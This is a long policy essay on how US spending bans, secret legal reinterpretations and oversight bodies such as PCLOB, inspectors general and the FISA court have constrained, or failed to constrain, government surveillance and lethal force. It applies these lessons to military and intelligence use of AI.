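| Clark amendment | 1976–1985 | Any help for military operations in Angola | Perhaps, after a delay | Aid from other countries |
| Boland amendments | 1982–1986, in several versions | Support for the contras by intelligence agencies | Not for about two years | White House staff and outside money |
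| Total Information Awareness | 2003–2004 | One programme and its successors | No | A programme in a classified annex |
| Guantánamo transfers | Since 2011 | Moving identifiable people into the United States | Almost at once | None for non-citizens |

Moving a prisoner is hard to hide, because it takes an aircraft, guards and a cell, and defence lawyers and reporters keep track of each detainee. Officials also cannot easily dispute whether they have moved someone, whereas they could dispute the purpose of an arms shipment. The definition covers only one physical act, but it is broad about who performs the act and which money they use. The second Boland amendment, by contrast, prohibited a wide range of conduct but named only certain agencies, and North worked for an office that it did not name.

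The majority in Congress mattered at least as much as the drafting. Few members wanted to explain to voters why accused terrorists were coming to their state. In 2021 House Democrats proposed money to close the prison, but the final funding act kept the restrictions. Negotiators usually start from the previous year's text, so the side that wants to remove a ban has to give something up. This habit has also helped preserve the Hyde amendment, a ban on most federal funding for abortion that Congress has renewed in some form since 1976. Annual renewal can therefore strengthen a popular ban, although it lets an unpopular one lapse quickly.

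### What a spending ban could do about AI

AI software is harder to control with a spending ban because the same product can do many jobs. Suppose the Pentagon buys a language model at a fixed price to summarize supply reports. An analyst then gives it phone location records and asks which phones were near a protest. The department signs no new contract, and the extra cost may be an hour of the analyst's time and a little electricity. By GAO's reasoning about the talks with China, that hour alone would violate a ban on spending money for mass surveillance. But auditors normally look for contracts and budget lines, and they would find none for this surveillance. The only evidence might be in the software's usage logs, which the department controls.

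The usual rules on moving money would not help much either. Section 8071 of the House bill bars officials from shifting funds to start a new programme unless the need is urgent and they have told Congress beforehand. But an agency that used an existing system for a new task could say it had not shifted funds or started a programme.

A ban would work better if it applied to something the government has to buy separately. An agency that wants Americans' location records usually has to buy them from a data broker, under a contract that an inspector can find. A ban on those purchases would therefore cover much of Amodei's example of mass surveillance. It would not prevent analysis of records the government already owned or received free from another agency.

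Section 8072 of the House bill bans spending on nuclear-armed missile interceptors at every stage from research to deployment. Congress could copy that wording for autonomous weapons, but violations might be harder to detect. A nuclear interceptor needs a warhead, while a drone with a human operator may become autonomous through a software update. It might be easier to withhold money until an official certifies in writing that a condition has been met. The bill, for example, bars the Navy from signing a contract to build the first of a new class of battleships until the Navy secretary certifies that the planned weapons are mature enough. A similar clause for drones would require the Pentagon to produce a document before fielding them, and it would be easy to prove that the document was missing. The official who signs would still need to be reasonably independent of the people who want the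 weapon.

### The defence funding bills for 2027

The House committee approved its bill by 34 to 27 on 24 June 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *House appropriators pass Calvert’s FY 2027 defense spending bill*. The bill's general provisions from section 8024 to the end, which include most of its spending bans, contain no limits on autonomous weapons or AI surveillance.

Two sections do deal with surveillance in general. Section 8087 bars the National Security Agency from using Section 702 to target Americans, which Section 702 itself prohibited before it lapsed in June. It also bars the agency from using FISA's business records provision to obtain the contents of Americans' electronic communications. Section 8075 concerns the integration of foreign intelligence and requires officials to handle information about Americans under the Fourth Amendment "as implemented through Executive Order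 No. 12333". A president could therefore change what this spending limit requires by amending the order. Neither section mentions data bought from commercial sellers.

The bill's provisions on AI and autonomy mainly fund them. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the bill gives $1 billion to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's organization for autonomous systems. Section 8141 lets the group use money for research, purchases or operations 15 days after the Pentagon sends Congress a detailed plan. The committees could object during that time, but the section does not give them a veto. Another $5.25 billion is for computing equipment. The bill bans buying certain restricted semiconductors with this money but does not limit what the computers may be used for. It also cuts the Pentagon's budget by $1 billion to reflect expected savings from AI and more modern business processes,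 which House Appropriations Committee Democrats called a "false assumption". The cut gives officials another reason to adopt AI quickly.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its defence bill on 16 November. The committee Republicans' summary, *Defense, 2027*, highlights $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an additional $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group. Neither chamber's bill appears to have become law by early December, so AI limits may come sooner from the defence policy act (NDAA), where restrictions are now being considered.

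The Democratic majorities that take over in January could still add a ban to a late funding bill for 2027 or to the one for 2028. Either would be as awkward for Trump to veto as the NDAA. They would need to word the ban carefully, because a growing share of defence money comes from outside the annual bill. The Senate committee complained in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that, for a second year, the administration had requested one-time funding for many core defence priorities. The Pentagon had committed only half of the money from the 2025 one-time funding law almost a year after Congress passed it. A ban limited to funds in "this Act", like the one on the National Security Agency, would not apply to the remaining money.

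## Limits that stay on paper but change in meaning

A limit can stay in force while government lawyers decide that it does not cover what an agency wants to do. The most influential of these lawyers work in the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a small part of the Justice Department that advises the president and federal agencies on what the law allows. Agencies treat its opinions as binding, and Just Security notes that an opinion stands until the office replaces it or a court rules otherwise. Unlike a judge, who normally hears both sides and publishes the reasons, OLC mostly hears from officials who want to act, and it can keep its opinions secret.

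An opinion also protects the people who rely on it. John Rizzo, a former CIA general counsel, called such advice a "golden shield". Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department's Golden Shield* explains that once the Justice Department has approved an action as legal, a later administration effectively cannot prosecute the officials who carried it out. Those officials therefore have less reason to fear a change of government.

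Secrecy delays challenges because people can't contest an interpretation they don't know about. A person who wants to sue must show that the government has affected them, and Congress has no reason to amend words that seem clear. The Brennan Center's *The new era of secret law* counted at least 74 opinions, memoranda and letters on national security from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), dated 2002 to 2009, that were still entirely classified. OLC also builds on its own precedents, as History News Network's *Shedding light on secret laws governing presidential power* points out, so one secret opinion can become the basis for another.

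### Stellar Wind

FISA's procedures were supposed to be the "exclusive means" of wiretapping for intelligence inside the country. But in October 2001 George W. Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept international calls and emails without a court order if one party appeared to belong to al-Qaeda or an allied group. The programme, code-named Stellar Wind, also gathered records of phone calls and internet messages in bulk.

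The legal opinion came afterwards. The Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) describes a memorandum of 2 November 2001 by John Yoo, the only OLC lawyer who knew of the programme. Yoo reasoned that the Constitution lets the president conduct warrantless searches to protect the nation, and that a law removing this power would be unconstitutional. He therefore read FISA as restricting the power only if Congress had clearly said so, and he found no clear statement. In his view, FISA was a "safe harbor" that the president could use but did not have to.

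Yoo did not mention FISA's 15-day exception after a declaration of war. That exception suggests that Congress had thought about wartime and chosen a limit. He also left out the steel seizure case, the leading decision on presidents who act against the will of Congress.

A draft report by the NSA's inspector general counted about 37,664 phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers that the agency targeted to collect the content of communications between October 2001 and January 2007. About 8 percent, or roughly 3,000, belonged to targets in the United States. The bulk records covered far more people, most of whom were not suspected of anything.

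Few people could have caught Yoo's omissions. His supervisor did not know about the programme. When the NSA's general counsel asked to see the opinion, the vice-president's lawyer refused but read him a few paragraphs over a secure phone line. The agency's inspector general found it "strange" to run a secret programme that raised obvious legal questions without learning the theory behind it. The inspector general and the NSA's lawyers still decided for themselves that the programme was legal.

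Yoo's successors, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, made the first effective challenge. After he left in May 2003, they concluded that his memoranda did not even describe some of the activities accurately. In March 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to approve the next renewal. Two senior White House officials visited the attorney general, John Ashcroft, in intensive care, but he would not overrule Comey. Bush renewed the programme anyway on 11 March. Comey and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign, and six days later Bush agreed to stop or change the activities that the Justice Department could not defend.

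The wiretapping itself continued. In May 2004 Goldsmith and Philbin finished a legal opinion that based it on the authorization of military force Congress had passed days after the September 2001 attacks. After newspapers exposed the wiretapping, the administration began conducting it under orders from the surveillance court. According to the Inspectors General, the 2008 law that created Section 702 gave the government broader power to intercept international communications than it had under the programme Bush had acknowledged.

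On 15 January 2009, five days before Barack Obama took office, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel disowned John Yoo's claim that FISA contained no clear limit on the president. Obama therefore inherited most of the surveillance, but not the legal theory first used to justify it. He did not need that theory because Congress had already amended FISA.

### Every phone record is "relevant"

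Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act let the FBI obtain records if there were reasonable grounds to believe them "relevant to an authorized investigation (other than a threat assessment)". In May 2006 the surveillance court accepted that nearly all phone records met this test. To justify collecting them in bulk, the government argued that it could trace a terrorist's unknown contacts only by searching a complete set, so the whole set was relevant. The government compared the orders to grand jury subpoenas, which can also bring in many irrelevant papers.

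One of these orders required a Verizon company to hand over its records of all domestic and international calls every day. The surveillance court renewed the programme 41 times. Analysts started from a suspicious number and looked up its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each phone had 100 contacts and none overlapped, a single search would cover about a million phones.

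In June 2013, Edward Snowden leaked the Verizon order, which let customers show that the government held their records. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), itself a customer, sued within a week. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), three judges of the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, held that Section 215 had never authorized the programme.

The judges accepted that relevance is a generous standard, but said that records must be relevant to something in particular. The government had named no specific investigation and was storing the records for possible use in future ones. Counting such records as relevant made the word "investigation" meaningless. It also defeated the exclusion of threat assessments, the preliminary inquiries that FBI agents can open without specific evidence. The same argument would have let the government collect everyone's financial and medical records.

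The government replied that Congress had approved this reading by renewing Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. Lawyers often argue this way when Congress re-enacts a law that courts have already interpreted. The Second Circuit refused to extend the argument to a secret interpretation. In 2010, members of Congress could read a classified paper in a secure room, but could not bring their staff or discuss it with them afterwards. In 2011, the House Intelligence Committee did not share the paper with other members.

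Judge Robert Sack pointed out in his concurrence in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Congress could in effect overrule the court's ruling by passing a new statute, because the court had interpreted a law and not the Constitution. Congress instead ended bulk collection under Section 215 a month after the ruling. The Second Circuit later wrote that Congress had "endorsed our understanding" of relevance, a claim that emptywheel (2015), a blog on surveillance law, treated sceptically. The phone records programme had by then lasted more than thirteen years, first on the president's authority and then under Section 215.

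### When is a killing an assassination?

The ban on assassination in Executive Order 12333 is one sentence long and does not define the word. Opinio Juris' *Assassination and the Koh Speech* (2010) observes that interpreting the text resolves little, and that much of the commentary is really about which killings should be acceptable.

Ronald Reagan first tried to get around the sentence. According to Just Security's *The Assassination Ban and Targeted Killings*, he signed a secret directive in November 1984 that declared actions lawful in advance if officials took them "in good faith and as part of an approved operation". He withdrew the language, restored it and withdrew it again in 1986 under pressure from the congressional intelligence committees.

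The U.S. Army's *Executive Order 12333 and Assassination* (1989), by the Army lawyer Hays Parks, gave a more durable reading of the assassination ban. Parks defined assassination as a kind of murder, generally for political purposes, so a killing that the law permits cannot be assassination. He argued that international law permits a country to kill in self-defence against an actual or imminent attack or a "continuing threat", including in peacetime. On this reading the order adds little to existing law, though it still rules out poisoning a foreign politician for convenience, as the CIA had once plotted to do.

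The government used similar reasoning to target individual terrorists. Bill Clinton issued directives on killing Osama bin Laden in 1998 and 1999. In March 2002, OLC wrote a memorandum about the ban for George W. Bush. Common Dreams (2015) reports that the memorandum was a "far broader interpretation" than later public explanations. In February 2010, OLC told Obama's administration that the ban did not prevent it from killing Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American citizen in Yemen, and a drone strike killed him the next year. The administration counted 473 U.S. strikes outside war zones from 2009 to 2015 and estimated that they killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 civilians. Independent groups put civilian deaths much higher.

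Donald Trump applied the idea to a senior foreign official when he had the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani killed in January 2020. Joe Biden had Ayman al-Zawahiri, the leader of al-Qaeda, killed in Kabul in 2022. After an American and Israeli strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in 2026, writers at Just Security argued that this put "the final nails in the coffin" of the ban. Parks might have disagreed, since he thought that in wartime a head of state who commands the armed forces may be a lawful target. But by 2026 it was hard to name a killing that a president wanted and that the ban alone would have prevented.

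In 2025 Trump's Office of Legal Counsel extended the self-defence argument to strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs. According to The Intercept (2025), the office treated the drugs as military targets and the civilians on board as collateral damage, and claimed that the United States was defending its Latin American neighbours. The ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo Secret* (2026) puts the death toll at 234. On 30 September 2026, more than a year after the strikes began, a federal judge found that the Pentagon had treated the office's secret opinion as its "effective law and policy". He ordered the government to show him the opinion so that he could decide whether to release it.

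### Why successors kept these readings

| Reading | Adopted under | Did the next president keep it? | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISA does not restrict the president's power over national security searches | Bush, 2001 | No | Bush's own lawyers abandoned it |
| Nearly all phone records are "relevant" | Bush, 2006 | Yes, with tighter rules on searches after 2014 | A leak, a court ruling and a new law |
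| Killing in self-defence is not assassination | Reagan and George H. W. Bush, 1980s | Yes, and so did later presidents of both parties | Still in use |

Obama probably kept the readings of the law he inherited partly for the same reasons that politicians come to support Section 702 in office, including fear of being blamed for an attack. The surveillance court had approved the phone records programme, so he could say that judges agreed with it. Because the reading was secret, it did him no political harm until Snowden's leak. After the leak, he kept the collection but limited each search to two steps from a suspicious starting number, which a judge had to approve.

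A new president can reject a predecessor's interpretation of the law. In January 2009, Obama ordered officials to stop relying on the Bush administration's legal opinions on interrogation. But he had campaigned against torture, the public already knew about the opinions, and the CIA had largely stopped using the methods they allowed. His attorney general still promised not to prosecute interrogators who had stayed within the limits set by those opinions. Obama did not have the same wish to give up drone strikes or surveillance, and a legal interpretation that gives presidents more room to act is useful to presidents of either party.

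### Buying data about Americans

The same kind of interpretation determines how far agencies can use AI to study Americans. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's location history from a phone company. In that case, the government had compelled the company to hand over the records. In January 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read the decision as requiring a warrant for data sold on the open market. Its staff had searched a purchased database of phone locations in the United States five times in two and a half years.

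The agency adopted this reading under Trump, and Biden's Pentagon defended it. In December 2023 the NSA confirmed that it was buying records of Americans' internet traffic, though not the content of messages. The intelligence agencies published a framework in May 2024 with extra safeguards for sensitive purchased data, but it is executive policy, so a later administration can withdraw it. Courts have not clearly decided whether *Carpenter* covers purchases, so the agencies' reading may be right.

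The Pentagon's rules depend on definitions too. Under a regulation from 1982, its intelligence agencies had "collected" electronic data only once they had processed it into intelligible form. An agency could therefore hold a large store of intercepted messages without having "collected" them. A manual issued in August 2016 broadened the definition to cover information as soon as an agency receives it, whether or not the agency keeps it.

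But under the same manual, information is "publicly available" if anyone can buy it, and the agencies may collect such information about Americans when an authorized mission requires it. A commercial file of phone locations arguably qualifies, though few of the people in it know that it exists. The manual forbids collecting information solely to monitor activities protected by the First Amendment, such as peaceful protest. As in Biden's AI framework, the word "solely" leaves room for collection that also has another purpose.

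### What cheap analysis adds

These rules mainly control how information enters a database, but AI changes what an agency can learn from information already there. A purchased location file may contain no names, but it shows where each phone is at night. A model that matches those places to property records, and the phones' daytime movements to clinics, churches and union offices, can infer a person's illness, religion and politics. The agency obtained each record lawfully and none states those facts, so its lawyers could argue that the inference is not new collection. Rules on retaining and searching data might still apply, but the same lawyers interpret those too.

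The Second Circuit recognized part of this problem in 2015. It cited research by de Montjoye and colleagues in which four known purchases were enough to identify 90 percent of 1.1 million people in credit card records without names. The judges also adopted a warning that if the government can search everything effectively, "everything becomes relevant to its investigations". A better search tool would then expand the government's legal power without any change in the law.

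Rough numbers illustrate Amodei's point about labour. Suppose an analyst needs an hour to piece together one person's life from purchased records. Doing this for a million people would take 500 analysts a year. If a model could do it for ten cents a person, it would cost $100,000. The model would make mistakes, but an agency looking for people to investigate further might tolerate many of them.

### How "any lawful use" changes with the law

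Agency lawyers are the first to decide which uses an "any lawful use" clause covers, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel can settle disagreements between them. In principle the decision belongs to a court, but the question may never reach one. When the government adopts a broader reading, the range of permitted uses grows even if nobody amends the contract or tells the company.

If the NSA had run Stellar Wind on a vendor's model under such a clause, the government would have told the company in November 2001 that the whole programme was lawful. In March 2004 the Justice Department decided that parts of it were not. The company would probably not have learned of that opinion or the 2001 one, which even the NSA's own general counsel could not read. A judge might later have found that the government had broken the contract, but the company would have needed highly classified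 evidence to prove it.

The companies that helped with Stellar Wind were in a similar position. Alberto Gonzales, then White House counsel, told the Inspectors General that it was important for the companies to know that the attorney general, John Ashcroft, had approved the programme. Ashcroft later wrote that he had misunderstood what some of the activities were when he signed the early approvals.

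The ban on "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance in NSPM-11 has the same weakness. A clause like OpenAI's on tracking Americans with purchased data is harder for lawyers to reinterpret. They could still argue about what "track" means, but a company could object to their reading without first seeing a secret opinion about FISA.

### The case for flexible interpretation

Officials who defend flexible readings argue that old laws have to work in conditions lawmakers did not foresee. Senior intelligence officials told the Inspectors General that FISA had not kept up with communications technology and that getting an order took too long after the 2001 attacks. An agency facing a threat needs a legal answer within days, but Congress may take years to change a law. Congress also often chooses broad words such as "relevant" so that it does not have to foresee every case. *Secret Law* (2018), an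 article in the *Georgetown Law Journal*, accepts that secrecy can have practical security benefits, since a published opinion may reveal what an agency can do. A new reading can also tighten a rule, as the Pentagon's 2016 reading of "collection" did.

These arguments are strongest in the first weeks of an emergency, but Bush renewed Stellar Wind about every 45 days for more than five years. Congress had amended FISA in the PATRIOT Act within weeks of the attacks, so he could have asked it for further changes. The need for the program was also less clear than officials said. The Justice Department's inspector general found that the program's information had value in some cases but "generally played a limited role" in the FBI's counterterrorism work.

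Secrecy also makes the legal work worse. Yoo's omissions went uncorrected while nobody else in his office could read his memoranda. The Second Circuit suggested that hearing from both sides may be part of why it reached a different answer from the surveillance court. Maurer (2026), in *This OLC Opinion Is 'Bullshit'*, argues that lawyers motivated to "get to yes" are prone to careless reasoning.

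Dawn Johnsen, who led OLC under Clinton, told the Senate that some opinions should stay secret. But she thought that when the office advises the government to disregard a law because of the president's own powers, it should almost always disclose that interpretation. Her rule would have applied to Stellar Wind in 2001, but might not have applied to the phone records programme, because the government claimed to be following Section 215. It also might not apply to AI surveillance if an agency's lawyers conclude that analyzing purchased records breaks no law.

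## Courts, inspectors and oversight boards

Several bodies outside the agencies have the job of catching officials who break a limit or secretly reinterpret it. Their usefulness depends on what they can see, what they can order and who can remove them.

| Watchdog | What it can see | What it can order | Who can remove its members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Classified files on counterterrorism | Nothing; it reports and recommends | The president, on the appeals court's reading so far |
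| Inspectors general | Nearly all the records of one agency | No change in policy; they recommend | The president, after 30 days' notice to Congress |
| Surveillance court | What the government files, plus arguments from companies and appointed advisers | It can refuse surveillance under FISA or attach conditions | Only Congress, by impeachment |
| Ordinary courts | What the parties can prove without state secrets | An end to an unlawful programme | Only Congress, by impeachment |
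| Congressional intelligence committees | Briefings and classified reports | Testimony and documents; funding cuts need the rest of Congress | Party leaders and voters |

The gaps between these oversight bodies matter for AI. The surveillance court has no authority over records that agencies buy, and the privacy board covers only counterterrorism. If an agency used a model to track protesters through purchased location data, the main checks would be its own inspector general and Congress, and neither could quickly make the agency stop.

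### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The 9/11 Commission recommended a board to protect civil liberties while the government expanded its powers. Congress created one in 2004, but put it inside the White House and let the president remove its members at will. In May 2007 its only Democrat, Lanny Davis, resigned after White House officials made extensive changes to the board's first report.

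Congress rebuilt the board that year as a separate agency. Its five members serve six-year terms and need Senate confirmation, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Congress also removed the provision that members serve at the president's pleasure, but did not specify when a president may fire them. That omission later became the central issue in a lawsuit.

The new board had no members for more than four years. The Senate never voted on George W. Bush's nominees, and Barack Obama was slow to choose his own. Four members took office in 2012. The Senate took almost a year and a half to confirm the chairman, David Medine, by 53 votes to 45, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Confirms Chair of Privacy & Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2013). Only the chairman could hire staff, so the board was barely working when Edward Snowden's leaks began a month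 after his confirmation.

Those leaks gave the board its first big subject. In January 2014 three of its five members concluded that Section 215 did not authorize the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, and the other two disagreed. The Second Circuit reached the same conclusion as the majority fifteen months later. The board also found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. Obama did not have to act on the report, and collection continued until Congress ended it in 2015.

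The board was less critical of Section 702, and in July 2014 it found the core of that programme lawful and valuable. In September 2023 it recommended, by three votes to two, that the FBI be required to get the surveillance court's approval for most searches for information about Americans. One dissenter was Beth Williams, a Republican who had served in the Justice Department during Trump's first term.

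Between these two reports, the board lacked its quorum of three from early 2017 until October 2018. MeriTalk reports that it was down to one member before the Senate confirmed three more. CCIA, the technology companies' trade association, welcomed the vote because European officials were about to review Privacy Shield, an agreement that let companies send Europeans' data to the United States. Such business interests may have done as much to revive the board as concern for Americans' privacy.

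### The firings of January 2025

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, a White House personnel official told the board's Democrats to resign within two days. They refused, and Trump fired all three. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, Trump himself had nominated two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, during his first term. The firings left Williams as the only member and the board without a quorum.

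LeBlanc and Felten sued. Judge Reggie Walton's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) describes the board as an independent group of experts that reviews the executive branch. He ruled in May that Congress must have meant to protect the board's members, even though the statute does not say so. Otherwise, he wrote, as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*, they would be "beholden to the very authority" they oversee.

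Six weeks later three appeals judges suspended his ruling. They reasoned in the D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) that Congress must use very clear language to limit a president's power to fire. The Supreme Court has occasionally inferred a limit without such language, but only for bodies that decide cases as a court would, and the privacy board only analyses and advises. The judges then paused the appeal to wait for *Trump v. Slaughter*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

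The Supreme Court decided *Slaughter* in June 2026, but the board members' appeal appears to have been undecided in mid-November, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged a ruling in their favor. A victory would now achieve little, because Felten could have served under Walton's order until January 2026 at the latest. LeBlanc's term runs to January 2028, but he and Williams would still be one member short of a quorum.

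The board still publishes reports because in October 2024, while it had a quorum, it adopted a policy that lets its staff issue some of them without a vote. The staff released PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) under this policy on 2 April, eighteen days before the section was due to expire. They called the programme one of the country's most valuable sources of foreign intelligence. NSA reporting from it contributed to 63 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025. The staff found that 98.5 percent of the FBI's searches for Americans had followed the rules in the months after the 2024 reforms, and they shared some officials' worry that agents were now avoiding useful searches. They also reported that sensitive searches, such as those for politicians, journalists and religious groups, had risen from 227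 in 2024 to 839 in 2025.

Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, dismissed the board's report as "a BethCLOB report", according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). A spokesperson replied that professional staff had written it under rules the full board had approved. The compliance figures broadly match those of the Justice Department's inspector general, so there is no particular reason to think the staff made them up. But some other findings rely on the government's own account, such as the statement that the government "has reported" applying the wider definition of service providers only in a limited way. In 2023 a sceptical member could have pressed for evidence or written a dissent. The board still exists, but with only one member it has lost the internal disagreement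 it was designed to have.

### The inspectors general

Each large agency has an inspector general, who audits it from inside and reports to both its head and Congress. Much of the evidence about secret surveillance comes from inspectors general, including the 2009 account of Stellar Wind and the 2025 review of FBI searches. An inspector general can read almost any record in the agency but cannot order officials to change what they do. The defence secretary can also stop the Pentagon inspector general's inquiries into intelligence or war plans on national security grounds, but must then tell Congress.

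On 24 January 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general by email, including the Pentagon's. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general. Trump gave no notice and cited only "changing priorities". Eight of the inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law, but declined to reinstate them because he could give notice and fire them again 30 days later. Hendrix (2025) thought that people might not have noticed the removals at the privacy board in January amid so many dismissals.

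An older precedent dates from 1981, when Ronald Reagan dismissed every inspector general he had inherited, then rehired some after Congress complained. For the next 44 years, new presidents mostly left inspectors general in place, and Congress wrote the notice rule partly to support that custom. The rule turned out to protect them for a month at most. The offices stayed open under acting heads, so audits continued, but outsiders can't tell which inquiries the acting heads decided not to start.

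### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The notice rule was weak partly because Congress doubted that the Constitution allowed a stronger one. For ninety years, Congress had protected the members of many commissions more strongly, by letting a president remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this limit for the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

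Trump fired one of its commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter, without giving any such reason. On 29 June 2026 the Court upheld her removal six to three and overruled the 1935 decision. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses it must answer to the president, who must be free to fire them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can probably now fire members of dozens of similar commissions without cause.

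On the same day, the Court upheld protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule. Ten days later, Trump fired two members of the Election Assistance Commission and a third resigned, leaving the commission with no members (Roll Call, *After Thursday night firings, election commission has no members*, 2026).

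Suppose Congress now created a commission on military AI, with five members from both parties and the power to stop an agency from using a model until it fixed a fault. Writing rules for companies, judging complaints against them and suing them all count as executive power, so a president could fire commissioners who did any of these things. A commission that gave orders only to the Pentagon would differ from the Federal Trade Commission, but its members would probably have even less protection from being fired, because they would also be interfering with the president's command of the armed forces. The limits could still be law, but the people enforcing them would keep their jobs only as long as each president allowed.

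A commission that only investigated and advised would have a better claim to protection from removal. The Court did not define the limits of executive power, and Congress could write the explicit removal rule that it left out for the privacy board. But this exception is not settled. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Roberts acknowledged that some offices may not hold executive power, but named only the courts and the Federal Reserve as examples.

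Congress could also place the watchdog in the legislative branch. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Roberts as writing that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". The Government Accountability Office already works this way. Its head serves a fifteen-year term and cannot be fired by the president, but has no power to order the Pentagon to switch anything off. After *Slaughter*, Congress will struggle to give a watchdog both real power over the executive branch and real independence from the president.

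The Congressional Research Service suggests other ways to limit presidential influence, such as requiring a quorum before an agency acts. A quorum rule helps if Congress fears what the agency might do, but it increases the president's influence over a watchdog, because a president can stop the watchdog from acting by firing enough members to prevent a quorum.

### The surveillance court

A president cannot fire federal judges, including the eleven on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The chief justice picks them from the federal trial courts for terms of up to seven years. They sit in secret and normally hear only the government's lawyers. Since 2015 they have been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue for privacy, and in 2024 Congress required such an appointment in the yearly review of Section 702.

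The court rejected only 11 of almost 34,000 applications from 1979 to 2012. It was a stronger check than that figure suggests, because judges often send an application back and approve a narrower one. Walton, the judge in the privacy board case and the court's presiding judge in 2013, told Congress that about a quarter of the applications over three months had changed substantially before approval.

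The court can reject surveillance rules, but it works slowly. In October 2018 Judge James Boasberg declined to approve the FBI's rules for searching Section 702 data. According to *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an encyclopedia article, the FBI had searched for more than 70,000 people who needed access to its buildings in March 2017, and for 6,800 Social Security numbers on one day that December. Searches had to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime, but the FBI had no such expectation for most of these people. Boasberg also objected that the FBI kept no record of which searches concerned Americans or why agents had run them.

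The government appealed and lost on the main point. In 2019 the FBI agreed that agents would write down a reason before reading the results of a search for an American. Even so, the Justice Department later counted more than 278,000 improper searches, with the worst period between late 2020 and early 2021. The number fell sharply only after the FBI changed its software in mid-2021. The court could force the FBI to change its rules, but it has no investigators and mostly learns of violations when the Justice Department reports them.

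The court told agencies to "re-engineer" their filter tools when it renewed Section 702 surveillance on 17 March 2026, according to administration talking points sent to members of Congress and quoted by The American Prospect. Senator Ron Wyden, who has read the opinion, told the Senate in April that the court had found "major compliance problems" (Congressional Record (2026)). Citing press reports, he added that the administration was appealing instead of fixing the problems.

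Hardly anyone can check his description. The government has 180 days to review significant opinions for declassification and publish them. The same administration met that deadline in 2025, when it released an opinion from March on 12 September (ODNI, 2025). This year the deadline passed on 13 September without a release, according to Baratta's *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (2026). Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by 6 November, according to VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), and EPIC sued on 24 November to obtain the opinion. Congress may therefore vote on renewing Section 702 before the public can read the latest ruling on how agencies have used it.

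### Why outsiders seldom reach a court

Ordinary judges hear both sides, but only if the person suing can prove harm. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702. They often spoke to the kinds of foreigners the government was likely to target, and some had begun flying abroad to meet people instead of phoning them.

The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the harm had to be "certainly impending". The plaintiffs would have had to show five things, all of them secret: that the government would target their contacts, use Section 702 and not some other power, get the surveillance court's approval, succeed in the interception and catch the plaintiffs' own conversations. He also held that people could not gain the right to sue by spending money on precautions against surveillance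 that might never happen.

Alito thought Section 702 would still face review, because prosecutors have to tell defendants when they use evidence derived from it. But the Justice Department had not been telling them. It gave the first such notice in October 2013, more than five years after Congress created the law and four months after Snowden's first leak.

People who can prove that the government watched them may still lose in court because of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence if disclosing it would damage national security. The leading case is *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), in which three widows sought the Air Force's report on the bomber crash that killed their husbands. The Supreme Court let the Air Force keep it secret. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained no obvious military secrets.

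The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, met the same obstacle. It used documents published after Snowden's leaks to argue that the NSA was copying its internet traffic, and in 2017 an appeals court let the case proceed. In 2021 the same court dismissed the case because the government could not defend itself without revealing secrets, and in 2023 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal. TechFreedom, a technology policy group, joined a brief arguing that the other ways to challenge surveillance, through the surveillance court and criminal trials, are "illusory" in practice.

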